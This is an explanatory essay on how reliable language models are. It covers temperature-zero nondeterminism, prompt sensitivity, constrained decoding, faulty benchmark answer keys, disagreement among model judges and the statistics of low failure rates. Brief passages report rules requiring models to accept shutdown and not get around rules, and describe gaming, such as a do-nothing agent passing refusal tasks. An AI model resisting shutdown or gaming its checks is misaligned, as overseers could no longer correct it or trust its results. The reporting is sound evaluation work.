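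Gnumeric, a free spreadsheet, copied Excel so closely that it had similar errors. After McCullough reported them, Gnumeric's volunteer developers largely fixed them within a few versions, while Excel's remained. The difference therefore had little to do with how hard the mathematics was. In a 2014 study of Excel 2010, the statistician Guy Mélard concluded that the long series of critical papers had begun to lead to improvements, mainly in the statistical functions and the random number generator.

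## Would a language model that always gives the same answer be reliable?

A numerical library's answers are slightly wrong, but it normally returns the same ones every time on the same computer. Language models on commercial servers usually don't, even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Engineers now know why and can prevent it, but the fix makes the model run more slowly. Measurements so far suggest that the fix improves accuracy very little.

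### Why answers vary at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, shows that the long-standing explanation for why a model's answers to the same prompt vary is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, graphics processors do many additions at once, in whatever order their cores finish, and floating-point sums depend on the order. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, admitted to having believed it. But the routines a model needs for generating text almost never add numbers in order of arrival, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives identical bits each time.

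The order does change, but because of how many requests the server handles at once. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Suppose the model has to add up 1,000 numbers for each request. With hundreds of requests, each core can compute a whole sum. With only one request, most cores would sit idle, so the software might split the sum into four groups of 250, add each group on a different core, and then add the four subtotals. The two methods round at different points, so the last digits of their results can differ.

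The answer a user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though no information passes between their requests. The server is deterministic if its input is taken to be everyone's requests together, but users know only their own request, so the variation looks random to them.

These rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slightly different sum can reverse their order, and the rest of the recipe then follows from a different ingredient. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports running 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for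 hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens in the same positions.

Thinking Machines Lab's main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". (Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.)

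The remedy is *batch invariance*, which means that a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. The software has to add the numbers for a request in the same order every time, for example by always splitting 1,000 numbers into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With such routines, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

### What repeatability costs

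A fixed method can't be the fastest for every batch size. In a separate speed test with a much smaller Qwen model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each on a single graphics processor. The ordinary software took 26 seconds, and the first batch-invariant version took 55. A version with a better routine for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, took 42 seconds.

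SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running models on servers, soon added modes of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as still in beta, though it runs on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel and the developers have tested it on dozens of models.

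Making one person's output repeatable can also slow down output for people who don't need it to be. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When just one of the 11 required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the rate dropped to about 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates text at full speed and then recalculates the tokens in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. It checks only the requests that require repeatable output.

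Newer methods are much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving. The highest ratios came from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them, but even at sustainable loads the built-in modes took about twice as long as Detent in the two cases tested. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as ordinary serving. It keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance which ones the server will use, so the batch can't affect the choice. *BlockLock* (2026) adds 5% to 7% overhead by always processing batches of the same shape, and *CoRun* (2026) similarly pads small batches.

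None of these methods guarantees the same output on different equipment. Thinking Machines Lab notes that another graphics processor, or another version of the software, may return different values. Xin and colleagues promise matching outputs only for the same model on the same set-up, including the number of processors. Detent's output also depends on its settings, as the version tuned for light traffic produced some texts that differed from those of the version tuned for heavy traffic.

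For now, repeatable output is mainly an option for people who run a model themselves, because customers of commercial services control almost none of the conditions it depends on. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs for requests with the same seed. OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters its configuration, but Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that replies can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are both the same. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that the parameter was marked as deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and missing from another. Many recent models also lack a temperature setting.

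### Repeating a mistake

Xin and colleagues also tested whether repeatable answers are more accurate. They gave a Qwen3 model 1,319 school mathematics problems three times: eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. In ordinary mode, changing the number of problems run at once changed the text on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed, and 93.6% of the answers were right. One would expect similar accuracy, because when a rounding difference changes the choice between nearly tied tokens, it is about as likely to replace a wrong token with a right one as the reverse.

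The Pentium gave the same wrong quotients every time, and language models can also repeat wrong answers, with much larger errors. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of gene measurements and asked them to select genes by statistical significance. The reference lists came from a standard statistics program. Riasat ran every prompt ten times and compared lists by dividing the number of genes two lists shared by the number that appeared in either, so identical lists score 1 and lists with no genes in common score 0.

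| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 borderline genes: agreement between runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes: agreement with reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All genes under a strict threshold: agreement with reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All genes under a relaxed threshold: agreement with reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Agreement between two versions of one prompt | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

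In another task, Claude listed 20 genes per run that weren't in the table. Picking out the rows below a threshold is so simple that Claude's score of zero may reflect a fault in how the experiment supplied the table. The experiment also used only one dataset. But someone who checked the models by repeating the borderline prompt ten times would have seen each of the three give the same list every time, even though only one model's list was correct.

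### Does the wording matter?

The last row of Riasat's table concerns another weakness. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may give a different answer when the prompt changes slightly. This resembles an ill-conditioned problem, in which a small change in the input greatly changes the result.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, make the comparison mathematical. Inside the model, a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, h. If a rewording changes h by Δh, the logarithm of the probability π of a given next token changes by at most about

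$$|\Delta \log \pi| \;\lesssim\; \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The first factor on the right is the gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to a change in h and corresponds to the condition number. The second factor is the size of the change. Liu and Chu found that pictures of the same kind of object became more alike through most of an image classifier, but prompts with the same meaning became less alike as they passed through language models. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between such prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70. When the researchers forced the distance to zero at one layer, the output became less sensitive to wording.

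They tested only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters. Their formula is an approximation that holds for small differences, and it isn't clear that a distance of 70 is small. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so a large value means that the answer could change but doesn't show that it will.

A deeper problem with the analogy to conditioning is that nobody has a good measure of distance between questions. It is clear what it means to change a number by one part in a million. But adding the word "not" to a question barely alters the text and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite may leave the meaning unchanged.

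A large condition number also means that the library isn't to blame for an inaccurate answer, since no better algorithm would help with the two almost parallel lines. But two wordings of the same question have the same right answer, so a model that gets only one of them right is at fault. It is more like the program that solved an easy pair of equations wrongly because it didn't swap them first. Different answers are excusable only if the rewording changes the question. Riasat's two prompts may have differed in this way, since one stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so Gemini's two very different lists could both be reasonable.

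Tests of sensitivity to wording therefore have to keep the meaning of each question the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a model rewrite questions from four sets of factual and mathematical problems, and discarded any version that failed automatic checks of its meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs of original and rewritten questions agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of cases. When the team tested 13 models at temperature zero, average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but in the worst case the answers to 23% of questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Average accuracy changed less because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

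Some of these changes could have been run-to-run variation. In October, the same group separated this variation from the effect of wording in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Four models answered about 400 questions in seven wordings each, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers differed in correctness (one was right and the other wrong) more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For example, answers from a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. At temperature zero, answers differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases across repeated runs and in up to 16.4% across different wordings.

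So on these tasks, a perfectly repeatable server would remove only the smaller source of inconsistency. Asking the same question five times is also a poor test of reliability, because the share of questions that a model got right all five times was up to 11.3 percentage points lower when the wording varied between attempts.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have exaggerated how much a model's answers depend on the prompt, because rigid scoring programs mark a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form. On one set of science questions, a Gemma model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, but nearly all of that variation disappeared when another language model judged the answers by their meaning. This is a fair criticism of the older studies. However, when people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions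 had the same result under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues consider this variation minimal, but it would be a lot for a calculator.

Results for more recent models are mixed:

- *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. After rewordings of the instructions, 84% to 89% of the labels stayed the same.
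- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain. It cautions that other rewordings might have an effect.
- *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) put 15 questions about bird flu to both models, with 30 runs of each question and five reformulations. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, average scores were between 0.93 and 0.97. Two long answers can score that well and still differ on one important fact.

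The October study tested mostly small models, so the best models of late 2026 may well be steadier than its figures suggest.

### Is repeatability worth having?

Joshi and colleagues think engineers are wrong to aim for output that matches bit for bit. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a system that always returns one of them hides the rest. Someone who gets "eggs" every time can't tell that "butter" was almost as likely. This could be dangerous in safety testing. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful reply to some prompt, a test at temperature zero will probably never show it, but a million sampled replies would include about a thousand harmful ones. They would rather have the probabilities stay the same from one server to the next, and the meaning of the answers stay the same from one run to the next.

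They are right about anyone who tests a model at temperature zero and then releases it at a higher setting. But the argument doesn't count against batch invariance, because a repeatable server can still sample. SGLang calculates its random choices from a seed sent with the request, so the same prompt, seed and temperature produce the same text, even when the temperature is above zero. A tester can try a thousand seeds to see how the answers vary, and then reproduce any answer exactly.

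Joshi and colleagues themselves call exact repeatability extremely valuable for debugging, some scientific audits, and regression testing (checking that a change to a program hasn't broken anything). A developer who edits a program and then gets a different answer needs to know whether the edit caused it. Xin and colleagues point out that an auditor with the same model and set-up could rerun a request and compare the results bit by bit, for instance to check that a company used the model it charged for. Gond and colleagues conclude that only certain tasks need repeatability and that creative work benefits from variation, so their system makes repeatability optional for each request.

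Repeatable arithmetic also helps when companies train models. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers, and another recalculates how probable each answer was and adjusts the model to favour those that scored well. If the two programs round differently, the adjustments are slightly wrong, and the errors can build up. Xin and colleagues repeated a training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had collapsed for other researchers. With ordinary software, the model's average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 within about 200 steps, and its score on a mathematics competition dropped from 29% to 8.5%. When both programs used identical arithmetic, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.84.

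## Can a correct answer from an assistant be specified?

Each division has one correct result, which the floating-point standard fixes to the last bit. If someone asks an assistant to summarise a report, many different summaries would do, and nobody could list them all in advance. But the person can still require, for example, that the summary be under 200 words, give the same figures as the report and leave out anything confidential. A program can count the words without interpreting them. Checking the figures requires a copy of the report, and deciding what is confidential may require a lawyer.

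### Fixing the form

Software that uses a model's output usually needs it in a fixed format. A common choice is JSON, which stores data in named fields, as in `{"city": "Boston"}`. Developers list the fields and their allowed values in a *schema*. They can ask the model to follow the schema or enforce it with *constrained decoding*, which blocks any token that would violate the schema.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual method. Before the model generates anything, the software turns the schema into a grammar and works out which tokens can legally come next at each point in the output. The model then scores every token as usual. The software sets the scores of illegal tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero, and picks from the rest. It then updates its position in the grammar and repeats the process for the next token.

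If the legal tokens had a total probability of Z before this step, each legal token s ends up with

$$P_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{Z}$$

Suppose a field must contain a number, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "about", 0.3 to "4" and 0.2 to "7". Then Z, the total probability of the two numbers, is 0.5, so the probability of "4" rises to 0.6 and that of "7" to 0.4.

The output will fit the schema as long as the model finishes before its length limit and the software can handle the schema. *STAGE* (2026) reports that a popular library could process only 798 of 851 schemas in one run. Libraries also differ in details that the schema leaves open, such as where spaces may go. In *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), a Gemma model's accuracy ranged from 73% to 80% across four libraries.

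This process doesn't make the contents true, and it can even hide a mistake. For example, a form might accept only "Boston" or "New Orleans". The model gives "Boston" a probability of 0.4 and "New" 0.6, but after "New" it gives "York" 0.99 and "Orleans" 0.01. "New" is a legal start, so the software picks it 60% of the time, and "Orleans" is then the only legal continuation. The form ends up with "New Orleans" 60% of the time, although the model gave that answer a probability of 0.6%. Without the constraint, the output in those cases would usually have been "New York", which the form would have rejected. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of result "wrong answer, valid schema."

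The software checks only whether the next token is legal. If it could compare whole answers, it would choose Boston more than 98% of the time. But *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that comparing them exactly is impractical for real grammars, so researchers rely on approximations.

### Does a strict format make answers worse?

Lee and colleagues also measured how answer formats affect accuracy. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for the answers in JSON or one of three other formats. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format lowered it by about another 1.6. Models recovered most of the loss if they first answered freely and then reformatted the answer. Three recent closed models lost little or no accuracy from the request, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano,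 lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions, enforcing a constraint never lowers the probability of a right answer that satisfies it. Each step divides that answer's probability by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is at most 1. The form with two cities is consistent with this, since Boston's probability stays at 0.4 and that of New Orleans rises a hundredfold. The proof assumes the model's reasoning is fixed, so it doesn't cover a constraint that changes how the model reasons. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error.

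In their experiments on eleven open models, enforcing a format worked at least as well as asking the model for it. The most consistent gains came from rules about content. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the software allowed only answers with exactly four letters.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), however, reports that enforcing JSON lowered the score of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters by 1.2 points and that of a Llama model of the same size by 25.3 points. A developer therefore has to test a schema on the model in question rather than assume from the proof that it is harmless.

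### Checking the result of a task

For some tasks, a program can check whether a result is acceptable even though nobody has listed every acceptable result. Programmers write *unit tests*, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Any code that gives the right outputs passes, however it works. But the tests cover only the chosen inputs, and they don't measure whether the code is readable or easy to maintain. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a study of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The study found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed the tests.

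Whether a solution passes a test can also depend on the computer that runs the test. *Veritas* (2026) ran the reference solutions to 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which agents work by typing commands. In its set-up, 22 of these solutions failed the tests for their tasks.

Agents that act on a company's records need a different test oracle. In the airline part of the τ-bench benchmark, the agent gets a written policy and tools for changing bookings, and another language model plays the customer. A program then compares the final database with the one a reference list of actions would produce. Some tasks also require the agent's reply to contain particular text.

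Comparing databases lets an agent reach the result in its own way, but it works badly when the right response is to refuse. *Veritas* identifies 24 airline tasks in the successor, τ²-bench, whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing gets the same verdict on these tasks as one that handles the request properly.

### When the answer key is wrong

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed τ-bench by hand in *SABER* and found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. In one, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy forbids compensation in that case, yet the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another key charged for two bags that should have been free. Other keys accepted only one of several valid outcomes, such as a booking with no checked bags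 when one with three free bags would also have been fine.

In 31 of the 50 tasks, the instructions lacked details that the agent needed. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, when the answer key accepted only one of them.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and retested three models, averaging three runs:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected tasks |
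|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. A company that chose a model from the original scores would have picked Claude Sonnet 4 and had no reason to suspect that the answer key was wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks and found 25 with errors. They learned only afterwards that Cuadron and colleagues had already reported many of the same problems. To find suspicious tasks, they looked for those that almost every agent failed, especially if more capable agents failed more often. Language models then judged whether each answer deserved to pass, and the researchers checked every question themselves.

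Removing the 25 tasks raised the average pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents had, on average, only a 1.6% chance of passing a faulty task all five times. An agent may hit on the one outcome that a bad key accepts, but it is unlikely to do so five times in a row. Part of the increase may come from looking for errors among the tasks that agents failed, since removing those tasks tends to raise scores. Keys that wrongly accept bad answers are harder to find this way.

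Wrong answer keys can lower some measures of reliability and raise others. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of tasks with the 26 that Cuadron and colleagues had found sound. Agents were more accurate on the sound tasks. Their stated confidence also predicted success better, because a wrong key makes an agent look overconfident when it is sure of a correct answer. Consistency did not reliably improve. The measure counts failing every time as perfect consistency, so an impossible task can make an agent look more consistent than it is.

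Later benchmarks have similar faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent found two, at $402 and $306, and correctly reported a total of $708. It failed because the key required the reply to contain "1628", which included the cancelled trips. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that 101 of its 580 tasks had to be corrected after a manual review before they were included. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) leaves out one of 100 items in a JSON test set because the item's reference answer is a copy of the schema.

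NIST confirmed its reference values for nonlinear regression with at least two programs. A comparable precaution would be to have two people solve each airline task independently, though both could misread the policy the same way. Princeton's leaderboard for agents, HAL, now offers the 26 sound tasks as a separate test, and its *Benchmark* page for the original version carries a warning about the other 24.

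### Rules of conduct

AI companies also publish documents about how their models should behave in general. OpenAI's Model Spec contains principles, such as assuming that users mean well, along with worked examples and limits on dangerous content. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude mainly explains the values the company wants the model to have. It leaves most decisions to the model's judgement but absolutely forbids a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons.

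Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The code should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than get around the rules.

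These documents have some features of a technical standard. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for division but only recommends it for sines, and the companies' documents likewise separate firm prohibitions from defaults. A few of their rules are easy to test. For example, a tester can order the model to shut down and see whether it complies.

Most of the rules are harder to test because they must apply to any request. The standard's rule for division covers only pairs of numbers, and anyone can calculate the required result. To test whether a model is objective, the tester must first decide what counts as objective. Rules of conduct can also conflict. If someone asks for information with both research and dangerous uses, answering may break a safety rule, while refusing may break the rule about assuming good intentions.

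### Would two testers reach the same verdict?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured this for OpenAI's Model Spec in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated over 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. They then gave the whole Model Spec to Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had them judge whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with it.

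On 5,000 replies, Claude found a possible violation in 48%, o3 in 36% and Gemini in 37%. Any two judges agreed on about 72% of replies on average. But judges who flagged replies at random at these rates would still agree about 52% of the time. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

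Many of the disputes concerned what the rules meant, and neither judge, Claude or o3, was simply stricter than the other. One user asked how a bank's algorithm for approving loans works, and the model gave a simplified example for teaching. Claude passed the reply because it was clearly educational, but o3 failed it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. In another case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the reply because nothing in it was false, while Claude failed it for leaving out established science.

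Zhang and colleagues chose requests that force a conflict, so testers would probably agree more often about ordinary ones. The judges were models from 2025, and trained people might do better, although the researchers thought people could also read the disputed wording in different ways. IEEE 754 leaves no comparable room for disagreement between two engineers checking the same division.

Even if judges agreed on which answers comply, that would not settle which answer is best. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. The judges passed all five, although some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused.

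*SpecEval* (2025) extended the comparison to the rules of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest. Both gave slightly higher scores to their own output when they applied their own company's rules. A company that wants a credible evaluation of its model should therefore use more than one judge, including at least one from another company.

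### Checking relations between answers

LAPACK's tests check a solution by putting it back into the equations, but there is no such check for a single summary. *Metamorphic testing*, which the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, can help when nobody knows the right output. The tester runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For sines, one such relation is

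$$\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$$

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can compare a program's answer for it with the program's answer for the sine of π − 1, because the sines of x and π − x are equal. If the two answers differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one is wrong. The test has to allow for rounding because a computer can't store π exactly. When x is 10⁻¹⁰, rounding in π − x can make the two answers differ in the sixth digit even if the sine function is perfect.

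Rabanser and colleagues give the example that an assistant should take the same action whether a customer writes "I want to cancel my subscription" or "please end my plan". Other relations require the output to change. If a tester changes the revenue in a report from $4 million to $5 million, a summary that gave the old figure should give the new one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes similar tests that check whether a particular change to an input alters a machine learning model's output in unexpected ways.

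The relation between sines is a theorem, but someone has to judge whether two requests mean the same thing. The tester also has to allow for ordinary variation between runs.

Metamorphic tests miss any error that preserves the relation. A program that returned 0 for every sine would pass, and so would an assistant that refused every cancellation. Some relations also catch errors that others miss. On the Pentium, doubling both numbers in a faulty division gave the same wrong quotient, but multiplying the quotient by the divisor exposed the fault. Claude's gene lists in Riasat's experiment matched across two versions of the prompt, so they would also have passed a metamorphic test, and only comparing them with the reference lists showed that they were wrong.

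## How low a failure rate can testing establish?

A tester who recognises every wrong answer still has to estimate how often they occur. An agent that fails one customer in ten has a 12% chance of passing twenty tests in a row, so twenty passes are weak evidence that it rarely fails. Aircraft makers aim for failure rates a hundred million times lower than one in ten, and two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't show that they have reached them.

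### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts at a task in two ways. *pass@k* is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

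and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. A programmer who can test code and throw away the failures may care mostly about pass@k. An airline cares about pass^k, because many customers make the same request and each of them gets one attempt.

Consider two agents that both succeed 90% of the time:

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 90% of tasks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
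| Solves every task with probability 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99999999 | 0.43 |

The second agent looks almost perfect by one measure and worse than a coin toss by the other.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, its average success rate would be 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of 0.4%.

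### The rule of three

Suppose an agent passes n tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent samples of real use, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. This *rule of three* says that n tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The last column below assumes that one agent works through the tests at ten minutes each:

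| Failure rate to establish | Failure-free tests needed | Time for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 57,000 years |

Failures make the requirement stricter. After one failure in n tests the limit is about 4.7/n, and after two it is 6.3/n.

Repeating a task doesn't add a new sample of real use. τ-bench's airline test has 26 sound tasks, and an agent that passed each of them five times would have 130 successes. These would be good evidence of its consistency on those 26 tasks. But as a sample of everything customers ask for, they amount to 26 tests, and the agent could still fail on up to 11% of other requests.

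The rule also assumes that the tester never makes mistakes. If one answer key in a hundred is wrong, even a flawless agent will seem to fail about once in a hundred tasks. A lenient tester is worse, because an agent can then appear to pass thousands of tests when it actually failed some of them.

### One in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked whether anyone could show that a program meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need about 340 years.

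Butler and Finelli then considered two shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, and to extrapolate the trend. But the extrapolation has to cover several orders of magnitude for which nobody has data, and each remaining fault takes longer to appear than the last. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 runs, they will fail together only once in ten billion. But a shared fault that appears once in a million runs would make them fail together that often, and ruling out such a fault at the required level takes as much testing as the direct method.

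Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion later that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. Suppose you begin with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then see it run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another s hours is

$$P = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

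When s equals t, this probability is one half. A thousand faultless hours give an even chance of another thousand, and about a one in a million chance of surviving the next billion. Anyone who is confident of a billion hours after a short test must have been nearly as confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such prior confidence in careful development methods, the record of earlier products and mathematical proof. They thought all three were worth having, but found no way to use them to justify a figure of one in a billion.

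Aviation engineers calculate failure rates for hardware from records of how often parts wear out, but they don't assign a failure rate to software. Instead, the industry's DO-178C standard sets a level of rigour for software that depends on how much harm a failure could do. At the strictest level, developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. When a decision in the code depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Designers also try to arrange the aircraft so that no single program can cause a catastrophe.

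This is a practical compromise, but nobody has shown that following the strictest rules produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. Even if a type of aircraft flew 100 million hours with no catastrophe caused by its software, the record would support no limit lower than 3 per 100 million hours. The approach also seems hard to apply to a language model, since no one can point to the parameters that carry out a given requirement.

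Makers of assistants have one advantage over aircraft makers, which is that they can run thousands of copies at once. A popular assistant may answer three billion requests within days. But someone has to decide whether each answer was right, and when the company updates the model, the count, strictly speaking, starts again from zero.

### Fifteen agents under test

Today's agents fail often enough for a few hundred tests to show it, so needing a billion tests is a distant concern. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (February 2026), described a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, based on about 500 runs of whole benchmarks. The final version, by Rabanser and colleagues, covers 15 models.

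The researchers used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. GAIA has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, which require an agent to browse the web, run code and read files. The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature zero where possible, and then changed one thing at a time. In one round, GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways. In another, tools failed with a probability of 0.2, for instance by timing out or rejecting a login. In a third, the tools worked but returned dates in another format or fields in another order. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as opening a customer's account when given only a name.

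They sorted the results into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Consistency* is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same. *Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions as a share of normal accuracy. *Predictability* is whether users can tell from the agent's confidence when it will fail. *Safety* is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do.

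Predictability needs a formula, because confidence can be right on average and still be useless. If an agent states confidence c (between 0 and 1) and the result y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its score over T tasks is

$$1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.79. It has perfect *calibration*, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks went wrong. If it stated 0.95 on the tasks it got right and 0.3 on the others, it would score 0.97. The ability to tell successes from failures is *discrimination*. The researchers measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

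Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores for 15 agents on these measures, combining the two benchmarks:

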